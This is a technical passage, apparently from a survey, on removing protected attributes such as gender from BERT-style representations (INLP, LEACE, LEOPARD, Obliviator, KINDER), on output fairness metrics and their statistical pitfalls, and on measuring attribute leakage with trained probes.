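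Leteno and colleagues proved that the dependence between H and Z puts an upper limit on how much the predictions can depend on gender, as long as the gender network is accurate and both networks are confident. This limit applies only to predictions, so a new attacker may still be able to recover gender from H.

### Erasing an attribute from finished vectors

Concept erasure edits the encoder's output vectors without changing the encoder. It requires those vectors and some labels for S, but not the encoder's weights. Most erasure methods don't use Y either, so the same edited vectors can be used for several tasks.

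Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from the vectors. It learns a direction w, and a vector's position along w determines the predicted group.
2. Remove that direction by replacing each vector h with h − w(w·h)/(w·w). All vectors now have the same position along w, so this classifier can only guess.
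3. Train a new linear classifier on the result, and stop if it does no better than guessing.

With two groups, each round removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions, along with anything else stored in that direction. Many rounds may be needed because the direction that best separates the groups is not always the one along which their averages differ.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a single formula:

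r(h) = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens them, which means that it recombines and rescales their coordinates until these are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies in the direction of its covariance with S, and W⁻¹ translates that part back into the original coordinates. The formula then subtracts it.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose four biographies have the vectors in the second column below. Each vector's second number is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and its first number depends on both gender and occupation. The women's vectors average (1, 0) and the men's average (−1, 0).

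| Biography | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Female nurse | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Male surgeon | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first number minus the second is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so INLP's first classifier learns the direction (1, −1). Removing it leaves the women with an average of (0.5, 0.5) and the men with (−0.5, −0.5), a difference that a second classifier can still use to predict gender. The second round removes that difference, but the vectors had only two dimensions, so this also removes the information about occupation.

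LEACE first whitens the data by switching to coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Here, these are u₁ = first number − second number and u₂ = second number. Only u₁ varies with gender, so LEACE sets it to zero. In the original coordinates, the first number is u₁ + u₂ and the second is u₂, so both now equal u₂. Surgeons end up at (1, 1) and nurses at (−1, −1), whatever their gender.

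Setting the first number to zero would also have equalised the averages, but it would have moved the vectors twice as far in mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE makes the smallest change, by this measure, of any linear edit that achieves its goal.

### What linear guardedness means

LEACE is designed to make representations linearly guarded, meaning that no linear attacker can predict the protected attribute better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues showed that a representation has this property exactly when every group has the same average vector. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) start from the same condition and look for a stronger one.

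Equal averages are enough because attackers such as logistic regression minimise a convex loss, one whose graph curves upwards. For such a loss, a linear attacker's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, the attacker could do at least as well by ignoring the input and always giving the answer it gives for that vector.

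Here, "beats" means that the attacker achieves a lower loss, not a higher accuracy. Suppose every man has the value 0 on some coordinate, while 90 percent of women have −1 and 10 percent have 9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't reduce its loss by using the coordinate. But a hand-picked threshold at −0.5 would classify 95 percent of people correctly if the groups were equally large.

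Linear guardedness also permits every difference between groups that does not affect their averages. If half the women have the value −2 and half have 2, while half the men have −1 and half have 1, both averages are again 0. A small neural network can easily learn to square the number, which gives 4 for every woman and 1 for every man. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee of INLP and LEACE as independence between S and every linear function of the vector. This is too strong, because the number in the example is a linear function of the vector and still reveals the group.

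Linear erasure lowers accuracy only slightly. In Mogharabin and colleagues' main comparison, INLP and LEACE each lowered occupation accuracy on BERT's vectors from 80.9 to 80.7 percent. In a second comparison, averaged over three training runs, accuracy fell from 80.1 percent to 79.0 with INLP and 79.4 with LEACE. But they chose each method's settings for the best accuracy, and INLP reduces accuracy little if it stops after a few rounds. The results therefore show how small the loss can be with mild linear erasure. They don't measure how much accuracy would fall if erasure removed everything a linear attacker could use.

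One way to catch nonlinear traces is to compute many nonlinear features of each vector and apply linear erasure to those. Several methods do this with kernels, functions that score the similarity of two vectors and implicitly define such a set of features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects the edited features only from linear attackers, so an attacker can still look for nonlinear patterns in them. On Bias in Bios, attackers facing the best earlier method they tested still scored 8 percentage points above chance with a frozen BERT, and 14 points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupation.

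### Removing nonlinear traces

Stopping every attacker requires the groups to have the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. Three recent methods aim for this directly, and a fourth matches selected statistics of the distributions. Using BERT's original vectors, Saillenfest and Lemberger predicted occupation with 80.0 percent accuracy and gender with 99.4 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for always guessing the more common gender.

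**LEOPARD**, their method, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. It learns which to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups:

MMD² = average similarity among women + average similarity among men − 2 × average similarity between women and men

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity, with values close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are identical, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. With this kernel, different distributions always give a nonzero discrepancy. A second loss term keeps the edit close to a true projection, which removes some directions and leaves the others undistorted.

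Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD handled strong linear signals poorly, so their better version runs a form of LEACE first. With 150 dimensions kept, this version lowered the attacker's accuracy to 55.9 percent and occupation accuracy to 65.5 percent. With only 50 kept, both fell to 54.1 percent. The final edit is still linear, so LEOPARD can remove nonlinear information about the protected attribute only by discarding every dimension that carries it. The method worked less well for dialect in tweets, where the attacker's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 57.2 percent and sentiment accuracy from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. Two older methods that edit vectors nonlinearly lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.7 percent and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9 percent.

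**Obliviator**, by Akbari and colleagues, reshapes the vectors gradually, in rounds of two steps. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which adds up how strongly smooth functions of the vector vary together with functions of S. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vector and S are independent. First, a small neural network transforms the vectors to lower their HSIC with S while keeping it high with the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the occupation labels. Second, Obliviator searches for functions of the new vectors that vary with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with S. Their outputs become the input for the next round.

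Akbari and colleagues report that trying to remove gender information in one step stalled before all of it was gone. The last traces took the longest to remove. On one graphics card, lowering the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4 to 70 percent took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60 percent to chance took 324 seconds.

The Obliviator paper shows the loss of accuracy only as curves, but Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reran Obliviator for comparison in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. When attackers were about 56 percent accurate, occupation accuracy was about 56 percent, or 61 percent if Obliviator used the occupation labels. These figures are roughly 20 to 25 points lower than with the original vectors.

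**The conditional autoencoder** that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 has a simpler objective. An encoder network e turns the vector h into an edited vector z, and a decoder network d tries to rebuild h from z and the person's group s:

L = average of ‖h − d(z, s)‖² + λ HSIC(z, S), where z = e(h)

The decoder receives the group separately, so z does not need to contain it. The first term rewards keeping everything else in z, and the second penalises any remaining dependence on S. Simai and colleagues proved that if the decoder rebuilds h perfectly and z is exactly independent of S, then z retains as much information about h as any representation independent of S can.

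At the same attacker accuracy of about 56 percent, this method kept occupation accuracy at about 74 percent, about 6 points below the original vectors. Simai and colleagues attribute the advantage over Obliviator to the first term. Obliviator uses HSIC to determine both what to keep and what to remove. A high HSIC favours information that suits the chosen kernel, whereas accurate reconstruction requires all the information.

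The proof assumes that everything in the vector apart from gender is independent of gender. This is false for Bias in Bios, because knowing that someone is a nurse is evidence about their gender. No edit can therefore remove all trace of gender and keep occupation fully intact. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small violations of the assumption did little harm. They also say that training may not reach the ideal conditions, so the proof does not guarantee its result for the vectors that training produces.

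The loss of accuracy also depends on the encoder. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a much larger model built to generate text, using the occupation labels. Occupation accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender was fully removed. This suggests that part of the loss with BERT comes from how its vectors mix gender with occupation, rather than from the real-world association between the two.

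**KINDER** applies linear erasure to nonlinear features. It computes up to 1,024 features of the form cos(ω·h + b), with random ω and b, to approximate a Gaussian kernel. It then calculates a prototype for each group (in the simplest version, the group's average feature vector) and projects out the directions in which the prototypes differ. Higher-order versions also compare how the features vary together within each group, so they can detect differences in spread like the one between ±1 and ±2.

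On Bias in Bios, KINDER raised occupation accuracy from 80.9 to 81.9 percent and reduced the RMS difference in true positive rates from 16.2 to 15.2 points. In the same comparison, LEACE reduced the difference further, to 14.5 points. Mogharabin and colleagues tuned KINDER and the other methods for accuracy. KINDER's gain in accuracy may come from its random features, which let a simple head use nonlinear patterns, rather than from the erasure.

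The paper's main evidence that KINDER removes gender is a measure of dependence, HSIC, rather than an attacker's accuracy, so it doesn't establish that removal comes without a tradeoff. On Moji, the most thorough version lowered HSIC between the features and dialect to 43 percent of its starting value, while the simplest version lowered it only to 97.5 percent. KINDER guarantees that the prototypes match after projection, which amounts to full independence only if the chosen prototypes determine the whole distribution.

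Of these four methods, the autoencoder has the best result for near-complete removal on Bias in Bios. The comparison is approximate because the papers used different attackers and Simai and colleagues read their figures off curves. A gap of one or two points in attacker accuracy therefore means little, but the difference between 56 and 74 percent in occupation accuracy is too large to dismiss.

### What each family needs and guarantees

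Constraining predictions usually requires a new training run, except with group-specific thresholds. Erasure edits the encoder's output vectors, so it works even when the encoder can't be retrained. However, it changes the input that the prediction head learned from, so the head generally needs refitting. Once fitted, nearly all erasure methods can be applied to new people without knowing their group.

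| Family | Labels for S | Access to weights | Retraining | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predictions | Training examples | Head, and encoder if it trains too | Yes | None for new data; lowers the measured gap in training |
| Reweighting, FairBatch | Training examples | Head, and encoder if it trains too | Yes | None for predictions; reweighting makes S and Y independent in the training data |
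| Group-specific thresholds | A calibration sample and every new person | None | No | The chosen criterion, up to sampling error, if new people resemble the sample |
| Gate | Training examples, and a group value as input for each prediction | Full | Yes | None |
| Adversarial and contrastive training | Training examples | The layers that produce H | Yes | None against new attackers |
| Wasserstein dependency | A small share of examples, or another dataset | The layers after the frozen encoder | Those layers only | A limit on how far predictions depend on S, if the network that predicts S is accurate |
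| INLP, LEACE | Examples used to fit the edit | None | Head only | Linear guardedness on the fitting data: exact for LEACE, approximate for INLP |
| LEOPARD, Obliviator, autoencoder | Examples used to fit the edit | None | Head only | Independence from S if the objective reaches its ideal value; none for the fitted edit |
| KINDER | Examples used to fit the edit | None if applied after training | Head only, or the whole model | Equal group prototypes, up to estimation error |

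## How is fairness measured in a classifier's predictions?

Measures of output-level fairness start from counts of correct and incorrect decisions in each group. Suppose a classifier screens 200 applicants from group A, 120 of them qualified, and 200 from group B, 60 of them qualified. It accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
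|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 96 of 120 | 48 of 60 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 8 of 80 | 14 of 140 |
| All applicants accepted | 104 of 200 (52%) | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 (84%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |

### Gaps and ratios

The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, here 21 percentage points. The selection ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here about 0.60, which is well below the four-fifths threshold. A common measure of equalized odds is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Both gaps are zero here, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity.

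An identity that Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use in their proofs accounts for the 21 points:

acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, or 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

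Accuracy also differs between the groups, even though their false positive and false negative rates match. The classifier is correct more often for unqualified applicants than for qualified ones, and a larger share of group B is unqualified. Tang and colleagues report both accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy here is 85 percent for both groups.

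Gaps and ratios can lead to different conclusions. If a tool accepts 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, the gap is only 1 percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 52 percent of one group and 31 percent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.60, but the ratio of rejection rates (48 and 69 percent) is 0.70. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap, but when few people are accepted, that is a much looser test than requiring a ratio of at least 0.8.

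Whether a selection ratio counts as unfair also depends on the cut-off. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a language model's rankings of equally qualified candidates whose names signalled white or Black men. Among the top 50 candidates, the selection ratio fell below 0.8 in 55 percent of the rankings and below 0.667 in 21 percent.

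### Many groups and many classes

With more than two groups, Tang and colleagues subtract the lowest acceptance rate from the highest. With many classes, such as the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, researchers need another step to turn a gap for each class into one number. Shen and colleagues follow earlier work in using the root mean square:

GAP = √( (1/C) Σᵧ (TPR of women in class y − TPR of men in class y)² )

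C is the number of classes and TPR is the true positive rate. If three occupations have gaps of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20, the mean of their squares is 0.0168, and GAP is the square root of that, about 0.13, compared with a plain mean of 0.11.

Squaring gives classes with larger gaps more influence. Reducing the largest gap by 0.02 lowers GAP from 0.130 to 0.119, while the same reduction in the smallest gap lowers it only to 0.129. Either change lowers the plain mean by the same amount. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) shows that both measures are cases of a generalized mean, whose exponent determines how strongly large values dominate. An exponent of 1 gives the plain mean, 2 gives the root mean square, and an infinite exponent gives the maximum, which is 0.20 here.

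Every class has equal weight in this formula, so the rarest occupation in Bias in Bios counts as much as the most common. Squaring also removes the sign, so a classifier that misses more women in every occupation can have the same GAP as one that misses more women in some occupations and more men in others.

Papers also differ in how they define a gap. Han and colleagues list nine ways of combining groups within a class and three ways of combining classes. One option averages the groups' distances from their mean, which for two groups gives half the difference between them. The 16.5-point gap for surgeons would then appear as 8.25 points. Han and colleagues therefore ask authors to state the underlying metric, how they combined groups and classes, and the number of examples in each combination of class and group.

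### Accuracy and fairness together

Most debiasing methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, such as the weight λ on a penalty or the number of rounds of INLP. Researchers train a model at each of several settings and plot accuracy against fairness. They drop any model that another model beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best fairness available at each level of accuracy. If the frontiers of two methods cross, neither method is fairer at every level of accuracy.

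Distance to the optimum, or DTO, reduces each model to one number. Shen and colleagues define fairness as 100 − GAP, with GAP in percentage points, and measure the straight-line distance from a model to a perfect score of 100 on both axes. Their plain classifier for Moji has an accuracy of 72.3 and a fairness of 61.2:

DTO = √( (100 − 72.3)² + (100 − 61.2)² ) = √( 27.7² + 38.8² ) = 47.7

A lower DTO is better, and improving either score while the other stays the same lowers it. The formula weights accuracy and fairness equally, so a model with accuracy of 80 and fairness of 60 gets the same DTO as one with accuracy of 60 and fairness of 80. A hospital and a recruiter might both want unequal weights, one favoring accuracy and the other fairness.

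The choice of optimum can change how models rank. Suppose one model scores 80 for accuracy and 85 for fairness, and another scores 75 and 91. The first is closer to an optimum of (100, 100), at a distance of 25.0 against 26.6. If nobody has exceeded 82 percent accuracy on the task and the researcher uses (82, 100) instead, the second is closer, at 11.4 against 15.1. Han and colleagues use 100 for both in their main comparison, but also illustrate an optimum with 82 percent accuracy.

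### The decision threshold

A yes-or-no classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for a yes. The gap in true positive rates between groups can depend on that choice. Suppose half the qualified applicants in each group score 0.90, and the other half score 0.60 in group A and 0.55 in group B. At a threshold of 0.50 the classifier accepts all of them, and at 0.70 it accepts half of each group, so the gap is zero at both. At 0.58 it accepts all the qualified applicants in group A but only half of those in group B, a gap of 50 percentage points.

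A fairness figure describes a model at one decision threshold. In Alsayed's *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a face recognition model's accuracy gap between groups fell from about 17 to 7 percentage points as the threshold rose. The groups were based on ranges of first letters in people's names, so the result is evidence about the metric, not about demographic bias.

Extreme thresholds make any model look fair by the usual criteria. A classifier that rejects all 400 applicants in the example has no gap in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and is right 55 percent of the time. Its accuracy still differs between the groups, at 40 percent for A and 70 percent for B. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports the same effect on two standard datasets, where very low thresholds led classifiers to give nearly every case the same prediction and made disparities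 trivially small. Accuracy was 50 percent on COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, and 70 percent on German credit data. A reader who did not know that 70 percent of the German credit cases had the same label could mistake that accuracy for a working model's.

### Few examples in a group

The classifier in the opening example has equal true positive rates among the people tested, but another sample would give slightly different rates. For two rates r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is:

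(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Only qualified applicants count towards the true positive rate, so n₁ is 120 and n₂ is 60. The standard error is 0.063 and the interval runs from −12 to +12 points, so the test is compatible with a substantial gap in either direction. The parity gap uses all 200 people in each group, and its interval runs from about 12 to 30 points, so there is clearly a disparity on that measure. Narrowing the interval for the true positive rate gap to ±3 points would take about 6,800 applicants instead of 400.

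This formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier recognises 12 of 15 qualified people, the equivalent formula for a single rate gives an upper limit just over 100 percent. The Wilson score interval avoids this, giving a range of 55 to 93 percent. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models by subgroup, uses the Wilson interval for rates such as accuracy and sensitivity, and lets users exclude groups below a minimum size.

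When any of four counts (people accepted and rejected, inside and outside the group) falls below 30, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a method that starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of rates as equally plausible. They update the prior with the counts and report the middle 95 percent of the resulting distribution of gaps. A group can still be too small for any method to establish a disparity. They calculate that if a classifier rejects 90 percent of all people, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be statistically significant.

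Noise also pushes summary measures upwards, because random differences in either direction count as gaps. If an occupation has 60 women and 60 men in the test set, and the underlying true positive rate is 80 percent for both, the measured gap will still average about 6 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries have this upward bias, and warned that it may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary. This bias is a particular concern for GAP on Bias in Bios, where rare occupations have as much weight as common ones.

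Many fairness evaluations don't report the uncertainty in their scores. Wilson and colleagues found that 21 of 28 sets of results on fairness in hiring tools gave single figures with no measure of variability. When a margin is reported, it may cover only part of the uncertainty. Shen and colleagues give the Moji fairness score as 61.2 ± 1.4, but that margin reflects variation across five training runs scored on the same test tweets. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on that particular sample of tweets.

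### A test set unlike the population

If an evaluator tests the hiring classifier on a set in which half of each group is qualified, the classifier accepts 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 45 percent of both groups, and the parity gap is zero. The gap among the real applicants is still 21 points. Moji's test set is balanced in this way, so measuring demographic parity on it gives little information about tweets in which mood and dialect are associated.

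Asiaee and Aryan proved that a classifier's true and false positive rates in each group stay the same after a change in base rates (the share of each group that is qualified), as long as the distribution of inputs stays the same among the group's qualified people and among its unqualified people. They also proved that a useful classifier that satisfies demographic parity will generally stop satisfying it when base rates change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other.

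The condition can fail in practice. If a hospital begins screening more widely and finds milder cases, its ill patients no longer resemble those in the test set. The true positive rate may then fall, with a larger drop in the group that has more of the new cases.

### Missing and inferred group labels

Many organisations lack the group labels that these measures require. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, attribute this to privacy law, rules against collecting the information and people's reluctance to disclose it. Organisations often infer the labels instead. American lending regulators, for example, have estimated race from surnames and addresses.

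Errors in inferred group labels can shrink or enlarge the measured gap. In the hiring example, if the inference assigns a random 10 percent of each group to the other, the measured acceptance rates become 49.9 and 33.1 percent, and the gap falls from 21 points to 17. If it makes half as many errors, but all of them place rejected members of A in B, perhaps because those applicants live in mostly B neighbourhoods, group A's rate rises to 104 of 180 and B's falls to 62 of 220. The gap then grows to 30 points, even though the labels are more accurate than in the first case.

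*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred with self-reported race in data on car insurance prices in North Carolina and found both mechanisms. Errors in inferred race mixed the groups together, which pulled estimates towards the majority group. The errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, which were related to prices. Moji may have a similar problem, because its dialect labels depend partly on the same words that the sentiment classifier takes as input. The direction of any resulting error is unknown.

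### Gaps that close from the top

A gap can shrink because the classifier does worse on the better-served group, which researchers call levelling down. For example, the word-count classifier from *Bias in Bios* would meet equal opportunity for surgeons if the true positive rate for men fell from 71 percent to the women's 54.5 percent. Among 1,000 surgeons with the test data's proportions of men and women, it would correctly identify about 141 fewer men and no more women.

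In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), Tomar studied simple classifiers trained on American census survey data. Group-specific thresholds chosen for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell less, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination.

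There is evidence of the same problem outside benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts who sees certain advertisements and must meet targets for reducing differences between groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced those differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

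*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of adjusting a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will succeed. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already better off. Reporting each group's true and false positive rates next to the gap shows both problems. In the surgeon example, changing only the men's rate could close the gap, leaving the women's rate at 54.5 percent.

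### Choosing a model by the reported metric

Developers usually train many versions of a model and choose one. If they choose by measured fairness, they tend to pick a version that measurement error has made look fairer than it is. Suppose 20 versions all have a true fairness gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The smallest measured gap will average about 4.4 points. Retesting the chosen version on new data would give an average gap of about 10 points.

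Shen and colleagues guard against this by choosing the model with the lowest DTO on development data and reporting its results on a separate test set. This protection weakens if researchers repeatedly reuse the same test set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) warns that a search among similarly accurate models can accidentally overfit a fairness metric, and that a company could use such a search deliberately to satisfy a regulator.

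The rule for selecting a model can also determine which debiasing method scores best. Han and colleagues compared four methods on Bias in Bios under seven selection rules, and each method had the lowest DTO under at least one. INLP's DTO was 41.9 when they selected its most accurate version and 70.2 when they selected its fairest. The fairest version must have lost most of its accuracy to be so far from the optimum. They propose comparing the area under each method's accuracy-fairness curve, which avoids selecting a single model. But an organisation still has to choose one model to deploy, and that choice may be unstable. When Tomar repeated complete audits with new random seeds, which also changed the sampled data, the recommended method differed in 53.8 percent of comparisons.

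## How is leakage from representations measured?

To measure leakage, an evaluator trains an attacker on some people's vectors and then tests it on people it has not seen.

### Training an attacker on frozen vectors

The evaluator first freezes the encoder and any erasure step so that H stays fixed, then computes a vector for each example and divides the people into three sets. The evaluator trains the attacker on the training set, uses the validation set to decide when to stop training and which attacker to keep, and computes the score on the test set.

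An erasure method needs its own data. In each of five rounds, He and colleagues held back a fifth of the patients for testing, then gave 80 percent of the rest to the erasure method and the other 20 percent to the attacker. This split imitates a hospital that applies erasure to its vectors before an outsider attacks them.

No person should have examples in both the attacker's training set and its test set. Two scans of one patient have similar vectors, so an attacker trained on one could predict the patient's sex from the other by matching the two scans. Elazar and Goldberg took their gender and age labels from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Their description of the data does not mention a split by author, so some of the leakage they found for gender and age may come from similarities between tweets by the same author.

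### Comparing the score with chance

In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues used, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube. Always answering "no tube" is right 92.6 percent of the time, so an attacker with 93 percent accuracy barely improves on that. Accuracy is hard to interpret without this majority rate for comparison. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem because any constant answer scores 50 percent.

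AUROC has a fixed baseline of 0.5, and it can also detect leakage that accuracy misses. For example, an attacker might assign a 0.3 probability of having a tube to every patient who has one, and 0.1 to everyone else. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it always predicts "no tube", so its accuracy equals the majority rate. Its AUROC is 1, since it ranks every patient with a tube above every patient without one.

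An association between S and the true label Y can also inflate the score. If 80 percent of happy tweets come from one group and 80 percent of sad tweets come from the other, an attacker that detects only mood could identify the group up to 80 percent of the time. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their attackers on balanced data, where mood does not predict the group.

### Why the score is a lower bound

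A better attacker may always exist, so a score shows that at least this much information is present. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived the bound for classifiers that read grammar from BERT's vectors, and it applies equally to gender or race. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between S and H:

I(S; H) = entropy(S) − entropy(S | H)

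Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so this is how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the group. Nobody can compute it directly, because the true probabilities p(S | H) are unknown. An attacker supplies estimates q(S | H), and its average log loss is:

average of −log₂ q(S | H) = entropy(S | H) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so:

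I(S; H) ≥ entropy(S) − the attacker's average log loss

With two equally large groups, entropy(S) is 1 bit. If an attacker predicts S with a loss of 0.8 bits, the vector reveals at least 0.2 bits about S. If another attacker reaches a loss of 0.6 bits, the bound rises to 0.4 bits, although the vectors are the same. An attacker that does no better than chance gives a bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of leakage.

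Pimentel and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should use the best-performing attacker, however complex it is. Akbari and colleagues similarly run several nonlinear attackers and report the highest accuracy. The evaluator should choose the attacker using validation data, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck.

Pimentel and colleagues also proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence as the sentence itself, provided no two inputs produce the same vector. An unlimited attacker could therefore, in principle, recover anything the text reveals, but encoders differ in how hard the information is to extract. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) therefore define leakage relative to a family of attackers, such as all linear ones.

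A representation can hide a protected attribute from one family of attackers even though an ordinary classifier's predictions reveal it. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with two-dimensional representations. Women's vectors lie in the upper right and lower left quadrants and men's in the other two, arranged so that no linear attacker beats a constant guess. A linear head that assigns a different occupation to each quadrant reveals everyone's gender through its predictions. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a head with only two classes cannot reveal gender this way.

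### Elazar and Goldberg's fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a weak test for leakage can be badly misleading. They trained recurrent encoders on tweets for two tasks, predicting sentiment and detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. With adversarial removal, the accuracy of the adversary, the attacker used in training, settled at around 50 percent, which is chance in their balanced data.

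They then froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors.

| Task and protected attribute | Fresh attacker, ordinary training | Fresh attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the experiment on sentiment and race, the fresh attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but its accuracy was 7 points higher than the adversary's 49 percent. The adversary is trained while the encoder is being updated to make it fail, whereas a fresh attacker is trained on a fixed encoder. The fresh attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7 percent on tweets that had not been used in adversarial training.

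Overfitting does not explain the result, because accuracy was still between 58.1 and 64.3 percent when the researchers trained attackers on 90 percent of the encoder's own training tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that at least nine of ten newly trained attackers classified consistently tended to contain rarer words, which may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to obscure them.

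Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh attacker's accuracy on race only from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, and with ten, the encoder could not learn the sentiment task. On data in which sentiment and race were associated, enlarging a single adversary raised the fresh attacker's accuracy from 60.6 percent to between 63.8 and 69.4 percent. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers should not trust the adversary's own score and should check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

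### Linear or nonlinear, large or small

A linear attacker usually finds about as much in unedited vectors as a small neural network does. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared the two on eight datasets and a wide range of language models, and the linear attacker did very slightly better overall. Both recovered gender almost perfectly from Bias in Bios. The network did clearly better on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments and their largest dataset. It also did better when they trained both attackers on Jigsaw and tested them on other datasets, so it was probably not just memorising Jigsaw's labels. More training data may let a flexible attacker find patterns that it would miss in a small sample.

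Testing with only a linear attacker can make linear erasure look nearly complete when small neural networks can still predict the group well. LEACE is a linear erasure method that equalises the groups' average vectors. After He and colleagues applied it to face vectors from four vision encoders, linear attackers reached an AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554 on unseen people, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same vectors.

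Another worry is that a large attacker may succeed through its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT. They trained attackers (called probes in this literature) to recover each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

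| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the memorisation task. The large network scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task and was far better at memorising. Limiting the training data also raised selectivity for parts of speech, with little loss of accuracy.

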